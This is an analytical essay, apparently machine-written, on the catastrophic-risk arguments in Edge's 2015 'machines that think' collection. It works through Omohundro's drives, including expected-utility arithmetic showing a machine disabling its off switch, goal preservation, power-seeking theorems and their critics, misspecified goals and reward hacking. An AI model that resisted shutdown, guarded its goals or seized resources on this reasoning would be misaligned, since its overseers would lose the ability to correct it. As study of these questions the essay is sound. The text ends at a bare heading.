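# The case for catastrophic AI risk in the 2015 Edge question on thinking machines

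## The 2015 question and the contributors who feared a catastrophe

In January 2015 Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas for a general audience, published 186 short responses to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" A few contributors, mainly artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and physicists, argued that machines more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and that work on preventing it should begin. Most others did not share the concern. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had already made the case at length in his book *Superintelligence*, and several of the worried contributors drew on his work.

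John Brockman, a literary agent, publishes Edge and puts one question a year to a large group of invited contributors. He opened Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) by observing that the philosophical debates of the 1980s over whether a computer can "really" think had led to new ones about how to deal with the AI that many believed already existed. On the dangers of AI, he cited Bostrom on superintelligence, the cosmologist Martin Rees on humanity's "final hour", and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had recently made headlines by remarking that full AI could end the human race. Brockman then raised lighter questions, such as whether AIs would expect civil rights and what kind of government they would choose for people. He told contributors to leave out science fiction, including *Blade Runner*, *2001*, *Her* and *The Matrix*, as well as Alan Turing and the other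 pioneers.

Brockman mentioned danger in his first paragraph, so a contributor who dismissed it was answering him and probably had none of the worried essays in mind. Omohundro (2015), one of the computer scientists who took part, says in *Edge Essay* that contributors did not see the other responses before submitting their own. The collection is therefore a set of parallel statements, and a poor guide to which contributors could have answered one another's arguments.

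The manuscript ran to 131,500 words, or about 700 per response, which is enough to state and illustrate a claim but seldom enough to defend it. Counts of the responses vary slightly. io9's *Edge Asks The Intellects* gave 182 early on, Edge's own page gives 186, and The Marginalian (2015) gave the number of contributors as 192 when it introduced the book version that October. The book, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, has 541 pages and changes some of the essays' titles, which can make them harder to look up. Thomas Dietterich's "How To Create an Intelligence Explosion—And How to Prevent One", for example, became "How to Prevent an Intelligence Explosion". The shorter title also appears in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a guide to the computer scientists' essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley concerned with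 the safety of smarter-than-human AI.

### The terms of the argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began his response on Edge with the way in which AI researchers usually describe a good decision. They start from a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows for certain what its action will bring about, so it compares actions by their expected utility: the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, for an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

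EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

Suppose that a delivery robot can take a fast road, with a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time (utility 10) and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving (utility 0), or a slow road on which it always arrives a little late (utility 8). A robot that maximizes expected utility takes the fast road, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is more than 8. If the designer lowers the utility of never arriving to −20, the fast road's expected utility drops to 7 and the robot takes the slow road. The robot calculates correctly both times, and its choice changes only because the designer chose a different number. Russell complained that AI researchers had worked hard on maximizing utility but had treated the choice of utility function as someone else's responsibility.

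No real machine computes this sum over everything that might happen. Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, traced the theory to 1940s work on microeconomics by John von Neumann and others. He added that the exact calculation takes too much computing power, so one can think of AI systems as approximating it with limited resources. The risk argument must therefore also assume that more capable machines will come closer to the ideal.

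The AI of 2015 was useful in narrow domains such as speech recognition and translation. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be a system that can learn, reason and plan across most domains as people can. In his Edge response, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave a working definition of general-purpose AI as one that forms abstract concepts from experience, reasons and plans with them, and acts on the results. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every kind of thinking. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2015) doubted that there would be much of a pause between AGI and superintelligence. He pointed out that computers already outdo people at memory and calculation, so an AGI would start out superhuman unless its makers deliberately limited it. Aguirre thought it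 quite possible that progress would stall for a while near the human level, until researchers found a mentally stable design.

One route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, quoted the passage in his response to disagree with it. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, made the weaker claim that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would most likely be quicker than the step from the AI of the day to human level. If either Good or Bostrom is right, people may have little time to correct a machine that turns out badly, which is why the risk-concerned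 essays so often return to the control problem of making sure that a system more capable than its makers does what they want.

### Who counts as risk-concerned

The label "risk-concerned contributors" covers those who wrote that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who called for work to prevent it. Both conditions are needed because some people who feared a catastrophe regarded the end of human dominance as fate, and anyone with ordinary good sense about new technology would want it developed carefully.

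Russell, Omohundro, Aguirre and Bostrom meet both conditions, and three more contributors fairly clearly do too. Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of MIRI, gave the most detailed account in *The Value Loading Problem* of how a machine could do what its programmers had specified and still ruin everything. Tallinn (2015), a founding engineer of Skype, took as his model in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had checked before the first nuclear test whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Max Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent much of *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015) on eight popular misconceptions, from "It's impossible" to "Humans deserve to be replaced". Harris and the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who wrote *I Think, Therefore AI* (Hillis, 2015), belong in the group less clearly.

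| Contributor | Field | What could go wrong | What should be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Computer science | A very capable machine maximizes a utility function out of line with human values, with perhaps "species-ending" results | Research on value alignment, including machines that learn human values by observing behaviour |
| Omohundro | Computer science | Machines keep themselves running and gather resources in harmful ways; people give machines destructive goals | Computing infrastructure with mathematical proofs of security; human values in machines' goals; legal and economic incentives |
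| Yudkowsky | AI theory | A superintelligence remakes the universe to fit a goal that only resembled the intended one | Technical research on giving machines the intended values, started early |
| Tallinn | Software engineering | People destroy themselves by accident with a technology that can develop further technologies | Much more AI safety research, and precautions |
| Tegmark | Physics | People lose control to machines that are smarter than they are and have clashing goals | Research across many disciplines, started at once |
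| Aguirre | Physics | The first AGIs are unstable, and a superintelligence that grows out of them keeps their flaws | Thought, before AGI arrives, on how to make a bad outcome far less likely |
| Bostrom | Philosophy | Superintelligence turns out to be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity | Talent and money for research on the control problem |
| Harris | Neuroscience, philosophy | An AGI develops goals incompatible with human ones; rival states panic at the prospect of one | Builders of AGI should anticipate its dangers |
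| Hillis | Computer science | Machines strong enough to hurt people drift away from their designers' intentions | Design human values into them |

These contributors disagreed about how bad the outlook was. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a full solution to propose, even in principle. Bostrom allowed that an easy solution might turn up, or that things could go well without special effort. Omohundro is the mildest of the main seven. He did not mention human extinction by machines, and he denied that intelligent systems would become impossible to control, since they must obey the laws of physics and mathematics. He still meets both conditions because he thought that goals such as destroying other agents were "unfortunately easy to specify" and that the computing infrastructure of the day was hopelessly inadequate against systems with such goals.

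As a group, they did not believe that the danger was near. Aguirre called his own estimate of the chance of near-term AGI unusually low. Bostrom wanted to spread probability broadly over possible dates, and Yudkowsky added that concern about superintelligence did not mean expecting it soon. None of them asked for AI research to stop. Aguirre thought that people could not stop it and should not try, and Harris found the prospect of never building an AGI nearly as frightening as that of building one. In 2015 they wanted a small field of research to run alongside the main one.

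### Cases near the line

Harris clearly meets the criterion on catastrophe. He described disorder even in the best case, where AGI is perfectly obedient but a few people own the machines and grow unimaginably rich while everyone else may starve. He offered less on prevention. He gave the people closest to the work the greatest responsibility to anticipate its dangers, and asked whose values a machine should have, but he proposed no programme. He narrowly qualifies for inclusion because anticipating a danger is a kind of work.

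Hillis based his worry on corporations and governments. People designed these organizations to serve the common good, he argued, but the organizations developed goals of their own, and they are so useful that billions of people could not eat without them. He expected thinking machines to be like that, "only more so", with possible results ranging from panacea to apocalypse. He also believed that the machines need to surpass humanity and will outlive it, much as children do their parents. That belief is odd beside Yudkowsky's essay, but Hillis still belongs in this group because he called the design of machines that design smarter machines the most important design problem of all time and insisted on getting the values right.

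Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, is a borderline case. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, objected to comparing an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which implies that researchers are accumulating a dangerous substance that might go off. He did not rule out an explosion, however. He thought the dangerous step was a system giving autonomy and resources to the new systems it had designed, and he wanted engineers to limit those resources. He considered this easy, something engineers do every day when they test new devices. He falls just outside the risk-concerned group because he wanted engineers to continue an existing practice, while its members wanted research that hardly existed.

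Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate and physicist at MIT, feared military AI most. Armies want machines that are alert to threats and skilled in fighting them. In *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, Wilczek (2015) warned that these qualities, slightly distorted, turn into paranoia and aggression. He imagined researchers waking up to find that they had made possible whole armies of clever, vicious paranoiacs. His remedy was "careful restraint and tact". A looser definition could include him, but restraint is a way of behaving, and he named no problem for anyone to solve.

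Rees is the most surprising omission, since Brockman's prompt had named him among the people who warn. He did ask whether robots would stay docile, and he pictured a computer that spreads through the internet and treats people as an encumbrance. He also reported that many in his circle wanted guidelines for responsible innovation in AI. But *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (Rees, 2015) presents human thought as a brief prelude to a machine culture lasting billions of years, in a tone closer to awe than alarm. Rees expected machines to take over in any case and did not call this a disaster, so his argument differs from that of the contributors who feared a catastrophe. He also held that the disagreement about AI was basically about timescales. Aguirre is a counterexample, because he thought AGI was probably a long way off but was still "deeply pessimistic" about it.

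Raphael Bousso, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, predicted that humanity will probably die out within the next million years, but he is clearly not one of the contributors who feared an AI catastrophe. In *It Is Easy To Predict The Future*, Bousso (2015) based this prediction on the assumption that people alive today are typical of all the intelligent beings who will ever live on Earth. He said the argument does not address whether AI will be the cause, and he did not call for preventive work.

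The founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google owned by then, are of the most practical interest because they were building such systems. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had long argued that everyone should take safety and ethics very seriously. They were delighted that the "AI Winter", a long period of disappointment and scarce funding, was over, but they thought some people had become too optimistic. They answered "It's not" to the prediction that human-level AI might be just around the corner, and estimated that the remaining technical problems would take a generation of talented researchers with plentiful computers to solve. This would give researchers time to work on the "many subtle safety and ethical questions" ahead. They found doomsday images in the media unsurprising, given how Hollywood had portrayed AI.

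The founders asked for care but did not say that AI could cause a catastrophe, so this section does not count them among the risk-concerned contributors. The two sides disagreed about how to use the time before advanced AI arrived. The founders expected the field to deal with safety as the technology matured. Yudkowsky thought that researchers might have to get safety right the first time they built something smarter than themselves, and he wanted them to start work on it even though the algorithms of the day were too weak to test a solution on. Timing does not explain the disagreement, since the founders' estimate of a generation fits within Bostrom's broad range of dates and Aguirre's forecast was no earlier.

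### How far the group overlapped with two young organizations

All seven main risk-concerned contributors had ties to MIRI or to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new Boston-area organization that promotes research on keeping powerful technologies beneficial. MIRI's guide covers 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers, and MIRI disclosed that three of these contributors (Omohundro, Russell and Tallinn) were its advisers and a fourth, Yudkowsky, was its researcher. Tegmark was president of FLI, Tallinn and Aguirre were among its founders, and Bostrom was an adviser. Russell said he sat on FLI's advisory board, in a passage reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. The two organizations were also close, and FLI republished MIRI's guide within weeks, under its author's name, as *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger 2015).

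The contributors' ties show in their essays. Tegmark described FLI's open letter on AI research and its conference of leading researchers. Tallinn praised the institute for organizing the conference, and Yudkowsky cited the institute's list of research priorities as a first step. Bostrom wrote that the first large meeting on a technical agenda for AI safety would just have taken place, almost certainly meaning the same event. Harris wrote his essay after returning from an AI conference. In his recording *Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled that even the people there who were trying to make the technology safe conceded that five to ten years could bring alarming progress.

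These seven essays came from people who had read one another and, in several cases, worked together, so their agreement is that of a school of thought. This doesn't weaken the arguments themselves, but readers can infer less from the number of distinguished people who made them. Hillis is perhaps the closest to an independent source, since he based his case on corporations and governments and cited none of the others.

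Members of such circles did not always write about catastrophe, either. The geneticist George Church and the psychologist Alison Gopnik were advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which Rees and Tallinn helped to found. CSER announced Church's and Gopnik's responses together with those of Russell, Tegmark and Bostrom. Church asked in his response how human rights might apply to artificial minds.

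## Why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off

Russell and Omohundro both pictured an AI system as something that takes the action with the highest expected utility, given the probability of each possible outcome and the utility the system assigns to it. Omohundro concluded from this that almost any goal gives such a system a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear, ambition or dislike of people. Much of the case for risk depends on this claim.

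Russell wrote in his response on Edge that being better at making decisions "is not the same as making better decisions". A system gets better at making decisions when it forecasts more accurately or searches through more actions, and Russell thought progress on both was speeding up. Its decisions get better for people only if U also matches what they care about. If it doesn't, even a superb maximizer can make decisions that Russell called "ineffably stupid". Suppose a program that plans lorry routes is designed only to minimize travel time. With poor traffic data it sometimes misses a shortcut past a primary school, and with good data it finds the shortcut every time. The better data improves the routes by the program's only standard but leaves the children at the school worse off.

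### The arithmetic of an off switch

Omohundro wrote that most systems will better meet their goals by preventing people from turning them off, acquiring more computing power, making copies of themselves and acquiring money. He called these "rational drives", his term for instrumental subgoals, which are useful for almost any final goal. He did not explain how he arrived at the list, but a small example is enough to show why avoiding shutdown belongs on it.

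Suppose a machine has a single task, worth 1 if it finishes and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Suppose it can also disable the switch, though the time and effort would reduce its utility by 0.01. If it does, it is certain to finish the task, and its expected utility is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A machine that maximizes expected utility therefore disables the switch. Its utility function doesn't refer to survival, and staying on matters only because the machine can't finish the task once it is off.

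More generally, if the task is worth V, the chance of shutdown is *p* and prevention costs *c*, then disabling the switch has the higher expected utility whenever *c* is less than *p* × V. The result is sensitive to the numbers:

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.90 | 0.99 | Disable |
| Disabling works only half the time | 0.90 | 0.94 | Disable |
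| The chance of shutdown is 0.5 per cent | 0.995 | 0.99 | Leave alone |
| The same small chance, but the task is worth 100 | 99.5 | 99.99 | Disable |
| The first example, with a designer's penalty of 0.2 for touching the switch | 0.90 | 0.79 | Leave alone |

The penalty in the last row is one way for designers to intervene. Omohundro allowed for intervention, since he expected harmful behaviour from these systems "unless they are carefully designed to incorporate human ethical values". But a penalty of 0.2 would not deter a machine with a task worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, because its expected value would be 90 if it accepted that risk and 99.79 if it resisted. Designers would have to set the penalty with the largest stakes in mind.

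The example also assumes that the machine's model of the world includes the switch and that at least one of the machine's possible actions affects the switch. An ordinary chess program meets neither condition, since it can only choose chess moves. The argument therefore concerns systems that act in the wider world and whose models include some information about their own place in it.

Copying itself would help a machine finish its task in much the same way as disabling the switch. If it starts one copy, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being shut down before the task is done, the chance that both are shut down is 1 per cent. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that a system would have reason to keep its copies in different places. It would usually still protect itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to its utility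 function than of any other system's. More computing power lets a machine search more actions and forecast better, which brings it closer to the ideal that real systems only approximate. Money buys computers, electricity and people's help. It is the least alarming item on the list, since firms legally pursue it every day. Any harm would have to come from how a machine got it.

### What the essay dropped from "The Basic AI Drives"

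Omohundro had presented this argument in March 2008, seven years before the Edge question, at the first conference on AGI, held at the University of Memphis, as his page *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) records. The accompanying paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argues that AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. It describes the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

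The paper's abstract has a longer list than the essay. Goal-seeking systems will model their own operation, improve themselves, clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro also discussed "exceptional systems" that will want to modify their utility functions, which implies that ordinary systems will try to keep theirs.

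In the Edge essay, Omohundro narrowed self-protection to avoiding shutdown, and the general drive for resources to acquiring computing power and money. He turned self-improvement into a forecast about the next generation of AI. He left out the drives to use resources efficiently, clarify goals and preserve one's utility function. He also weakened the claim. In 2008 he predicted that the drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", but in 2015 he wrote of what "most systems" would do.

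The most serious omission is the tendency to keep one's utility function. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this goal-content integrity and thought it in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can move to another computer or duplicate itself, so it may have little reason to protect any particular copy. But if someone gives it a new goal, it stops working towards the old one. In the off-switch example, a machine reprogrammed to do something else contributes 0 to the original task, just as it would if it were off. A machine might therefore resist having its goal changed even if it didn't resist being paused, and its makers would need to change the goal if they had given it the wrong one.

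Bostrom allowed that an agent might change its own goals in some cases. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trust it, or discard part of its utility function if storing it takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* gives a similar example, in which a system accepts law-abiding terms in its utility function to stay out of prison. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and their co-author go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

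Bostrom objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and that willpower might resist. He pointed out that people do not normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so helps them with most of their other goals. He preferred the term "convergent instrumental values". His claim about survival was also more modest than the popular image of a machine that will do anything to stay alive. He said that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care "to some degree" about being around to achieve it.

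### Goals apart from reasoning

Omohundro's argument would fail if very intelligent machines came to have good goals simply by being intelligent, as some people had argued they would. He replied that a rational system's goals are "completely separable" from how it reasons and how it pictures the world. In the expected-utility formula, P represents what the system knows and U represents its goals, so someone can replace U without changing P and get a machine that pursues the new goal with all its old skill. Omohundro worried that people would deliberately give beneficial systems harmful goals.

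Bostrom's version is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it can have. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. On that definition, the thesis could hold even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a machine could plan superbly without being able to understand those truths fully. Bostrom meant the thesis as a claim about what is possible, and he warned that giving a superintelligence the goal one wants might not be easy in practice.

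The philosopher Vincent Müller argues that this definition creates a problem, because the usual argument for catastrophe relies on two notions of intelligence. The claim that machines will outgrow human control requires general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis requires only the instrumental kind. If general intelligence includes thinking about which goals are worth having, then a machine that outdoes people at everything would outdo them at that too. Bostrom can reply that a system strong only in planning could be very powerful. That seems right, but it leaves open whether planning skill alone would let a machine surpass people in every domain that matters for control.

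### Pinker and the alpha male

In the same collection, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argued in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". History has produced the occasional megalomaniacal despot, he wrote, but such people got their motives from natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He found it telling that so few prophets of AI imagined it developing along female lines, able to solve problems and with no desire to dominate anyone.

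Pinker started from almost the same premise as Omohundro. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and added that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". Omohundro argued from this separation of goals and reasoning that clever machines will not automatically be kind, and Pinker that they will not automatically be cruel. Both can be right about this, but they disagree about what a machine will do once somebody has given it a goal.

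Pinker asked why an AI system would want to disable its safeguards. In the off-switch example, even an entirely placid machine would do so because 0.99 is more than 0.90. His diagnosis doesn't apply to this calculation, though it fits films about robot conquerors well enough. He came close to the instrumental argument when he mentioned a system so intent on a programmed goal, such as commandeering energy, that it overrides human safety. His response to that case relied on engineers' precautions and the slow pace of progress rather than on psychology. He had not seen Omohundro's essay, so it would be unfair to fault him for not answering it.

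Two other contributors based their objections on survival rather than dominance. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, argued that self-interest belongs to things that "want" to stay alive and that computers do not mind being off. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister (2015), in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, held that a computer does not care about survival because evolution did not design it. Omohundro could accept both arguments, since the machine in the example disables its switch even though it does not mind being off. The claim in Baumeister's title that machines don't want is more damaging to Omohundro's case, because a machine that wants nothing has no final goal and therefore no subgoals.

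### Counting goals

Omohundro's claim was about most systems, but for years its defenders had only examples to support it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something like it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They recalled a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in which a machine turns the planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. They also noted that others suspect such fears merely treat machines as if they were human.

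Their model is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states in which each action leads, perhaps with some randomness, to another state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions:

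POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V\* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being there at the start, E is the average over reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in a shutdown state gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent free to settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which is 2/3 on average, so the shutdown state has less power in this sense.

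To work out what is optimal for "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues took a reward function, swapped around which states get which rewards, and counted how often each outcome came out best. For example, a machine might have to settle for ever in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the garden. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can go to these states in six ways, and off gets the 3 in only two of them. With a thousand states, off is best in one arrangement out of a thousand. The full theorem covers more complicated worlds, and it implies that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They illustrated this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but varying the rewards. Staying alive was optimal for most reward functions, though most of these look nothing like the game's real score.

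The proof covers optimal policies in finite worlds, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex ones. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. The 2019 paper ends with a conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. Turner and colleagues did not prove this claim, which is the one that would matter most for a catastrophe.

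The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticised the reliance on counting states. He suggested replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the machine can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger is easy to remedy, or a sophisticated machine would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another. In the latter case, we can infer little about what a machine will do, including whether it will resist shutdown, from the number of states it can reach.

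I think this is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence about real machines, but it doesn't affect the off-switch example, which depends on the content of the machine's goal. A machine with a task to finish in the world gets 0 from Dreamland, however large Dreamland is, because the task stays undone.

Thorstad's other main objection, which supports the same conclusion, is that an agent acts on the values it has, so it matters little how it would act if those values were shuffled. For example, he would help an old lady across the street, and this isn't luck just because there are many ways he could rob or blackmail her instead. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

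### Useful to have, rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used a similar approach and reached a more sceptical result. He imagined a superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome, and asked what it would probably choose. If it faces a single decision with no later choices, it is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even when only one of them would keep it running.

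He did find three biases. The machine is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results, and it tends to keep its present desires. It also tends to keep its choices open. He illustrated this with a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the machine takes one. With ten prizes, the chance that the first is the one it likes best is only one in ten, so it will probably wait.

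Gallow showed that a tendency to keep choices open, which resembles Turner and colleagues' result, can work against survival. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if it survives, brings the same choice again. All else being equal, a machine with random desires is more likely to favour roulette, because more choices follow it. The safe option closes off later choices in this game, as shutdown does in Turner and colleagues' worlds. Gallow also considered machines that care about their acts as well as the states those acts lead to. A machine that loves calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize resources.

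Gallow concluded that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence. He thought the bias towards keeping one's desires was the most plausible as a general tendency, but Omohundro had left that drive out of his Edge essay.

Gallow's simplest point is that something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he is not likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too long and he would probably fail. In the off-switch example, the action is worth taking only if *c* is less than *p* × V. For Gallow's machine that must fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, almost nothing on Omohundro's list meets this condition, since hoarding computers, for example, would only delay the milk. Some defenders reply that costs shrink as intelligence grows. Gallow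 answered that a cost is something the agent does not want, so nobody can know that costs are low without knowing the agent's desires.

Thorstad took the same distinction further. He has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even if machines sometimes pursue power, the case for catastrophe requires that they pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad found no good argument that they would.

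Gallow's doubts and Turner and colleagues' theorem both rest on goals drawn or shuffled without regard to what designers intend, but nobody builds machines that way. For a machine with a known goal, one can calculate directly whether resisting shutdown yields more utility. It does when the goal is large or open-ended, shutdown is a real possibility, preventing it takes little effort, and nothing else in the utility function counts against resistance. Omohundro's claim about "most systems" is too strong if it covers all possible goals. It is more defensible for ambitious tasks that reach far into the future, and people have commercial reasons to give machines such tasks.

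### Whether current systems maximize anything

This reasoning applies to a system only insofar as it behaves like a maximizer. According to Russell, the modern view is that AI's purpose is to maximize expected utility "to the extent possible." Gallow wondered why a machine could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of these things. Thorstad thought it far from obvious that artificial agents are well modeled as having and optimizing goals.

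The question is pressing for language models because a user's request does not enter them as a utility function. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. A strict maximizer of the stated aim would have considered whether the plan would bring a cure sooner, so the model was at least not treating the instruction as its whole utility function.

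The test is weak evidence, because GPT-4o was far from the best model even by Thorstad's account, and a model can describe the right choice in conversation but fail to make it when it has tools and a long task. Training can also make a system more like the maximizer in the off-switch example. Turner and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, aims to push learned policies towards optimal ones. A poor maximizer may become a better one as its developers reward it for finishing harder tasks.

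## How a machine could end up with the wrong goal

If a machine's goal matched what people want, its tendency to protect itself and gather resources would be much less worrying. The contributors who worried about risk therefore also had to explain how competent, well-meaning designers could give a machine a bad goal. They offer two explanations and often don't distinguish between them. Russell describes people writing down the wrong utility function, while Yudkowsky describes a machine that learns something else from correct examples of what people want.

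### Writing down the wrong function

Russell's example on Edge is a machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paper clips. It may invent incredible technologies to turn all the reachable mass in the universe into paper clips, but Russell thought its decisions would still be "just plain dumb". The philosopher Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, credits the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. In Petersen's telling, a paperclip company happens to be the first to work out how to build real AI.

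Russell noted that operations research, statistics and economics also leave it to someone else to specify the utility function. When a system does something awful, researchers say that its decisions were great and only the function was wrong, which is "not the AI system's fault". Russell asked why not. He wrote that people would blame him if he behaved that way, because we expect a person to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

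An objective that leaves out even one thing can lead to extreme results. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) quotes Russell's explanation from 2014. If the objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a greenhouse controller's score counts only the tomato yield. If each extra degree of heat adds a few grams of tomatoes, the controller keeps heating even when the greenhouse is too hot for workers to enter, because their comfort has no weight in the score.

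Petersen pointed out that even the paperclip goal would be hard to write down. Designers would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they would snap at once, and clips in a computer simulation. If a clip must have a real chance of holding paper for somebody, the machine is considerably less threatening, because it has to leave some paper and some people. Designers could settle a few of these questions in advance but not all of them, which is one reason to have a machine learn its goal instead.

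### Learning the wrong goal from good examples

In Yudkowsky's example, designers show a learning algorithm happy, smiling people and label these cases as high in value. At first the machine makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Later, when it is clever enough to invent molecular nanotechnology, it "tiles the universe with tiny molecular smiley-faces". The designers labeled every case correctly, but the examples fitted two goals, happiness and the look of happiness, and the machine acquired the second.

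Testing might not reveal this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the machine always takes the available action that makes its detector count the most smiles.

| Action | Smiles detected | Real happiness | Which machine can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 10 | 5 | Weak or strong |
| Help people with their problems | 100 | 80 | Weak or strong |
| Manufacture tiny smiley faces | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | Strong only |

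The weak machine helps people, which is what its designers would choose. Repeating the test would not reveal a fault, because the first two actions rank in the same order whether they are judged by smiles or by happiness. The strong machine has the same detector and the same rule for choosing, but it manufactures faces because it has more actions to choose from.

The strong machine would try to make the faces even if it were very unlikely to succeed. With a one-in-a-million chance of success and no smiles if it fails, the expected number of smiles is 1,000, ten times what it gets from helping. Capping the score would remove this incentive. If only the first 100 smiles counted, helping would already earn the maximum, while trying to make the faces would almost certainly earn nothing. Soares thought some form of "limited optimization" was a promising line of research, though he did not pursue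 it.

Designers could also add a rule against tiny faces, but Soares argued that such patches do not solve the problem. If the designers insist on real people, the system may drug them, and if the designers forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each rule blocks one method, and the system switches to the closest one the rules allow because it is still maximizing the count.

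He had a real, harmless example of a search finding a route that nobody had considered. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on an algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. It instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. This is an early case of what engineers now call reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way that its designers did not intend. The algorithm was very simple, so this kind of failure does not require much intelligence. The example doesn't show whether the problem gets worse as systems become more intelligent.

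A learned goal can also go wrong when the machine's model of the world improves. Soares imagined programmers training a system to make diamond, using examples labeled with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then discovers nuclear physics, and the basic objects in its new model are protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. Its tool for finding carbon may now find none, which would leave the system indifferent between almost all outcomes.

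### Hibbard's proposal and the quarrel over it

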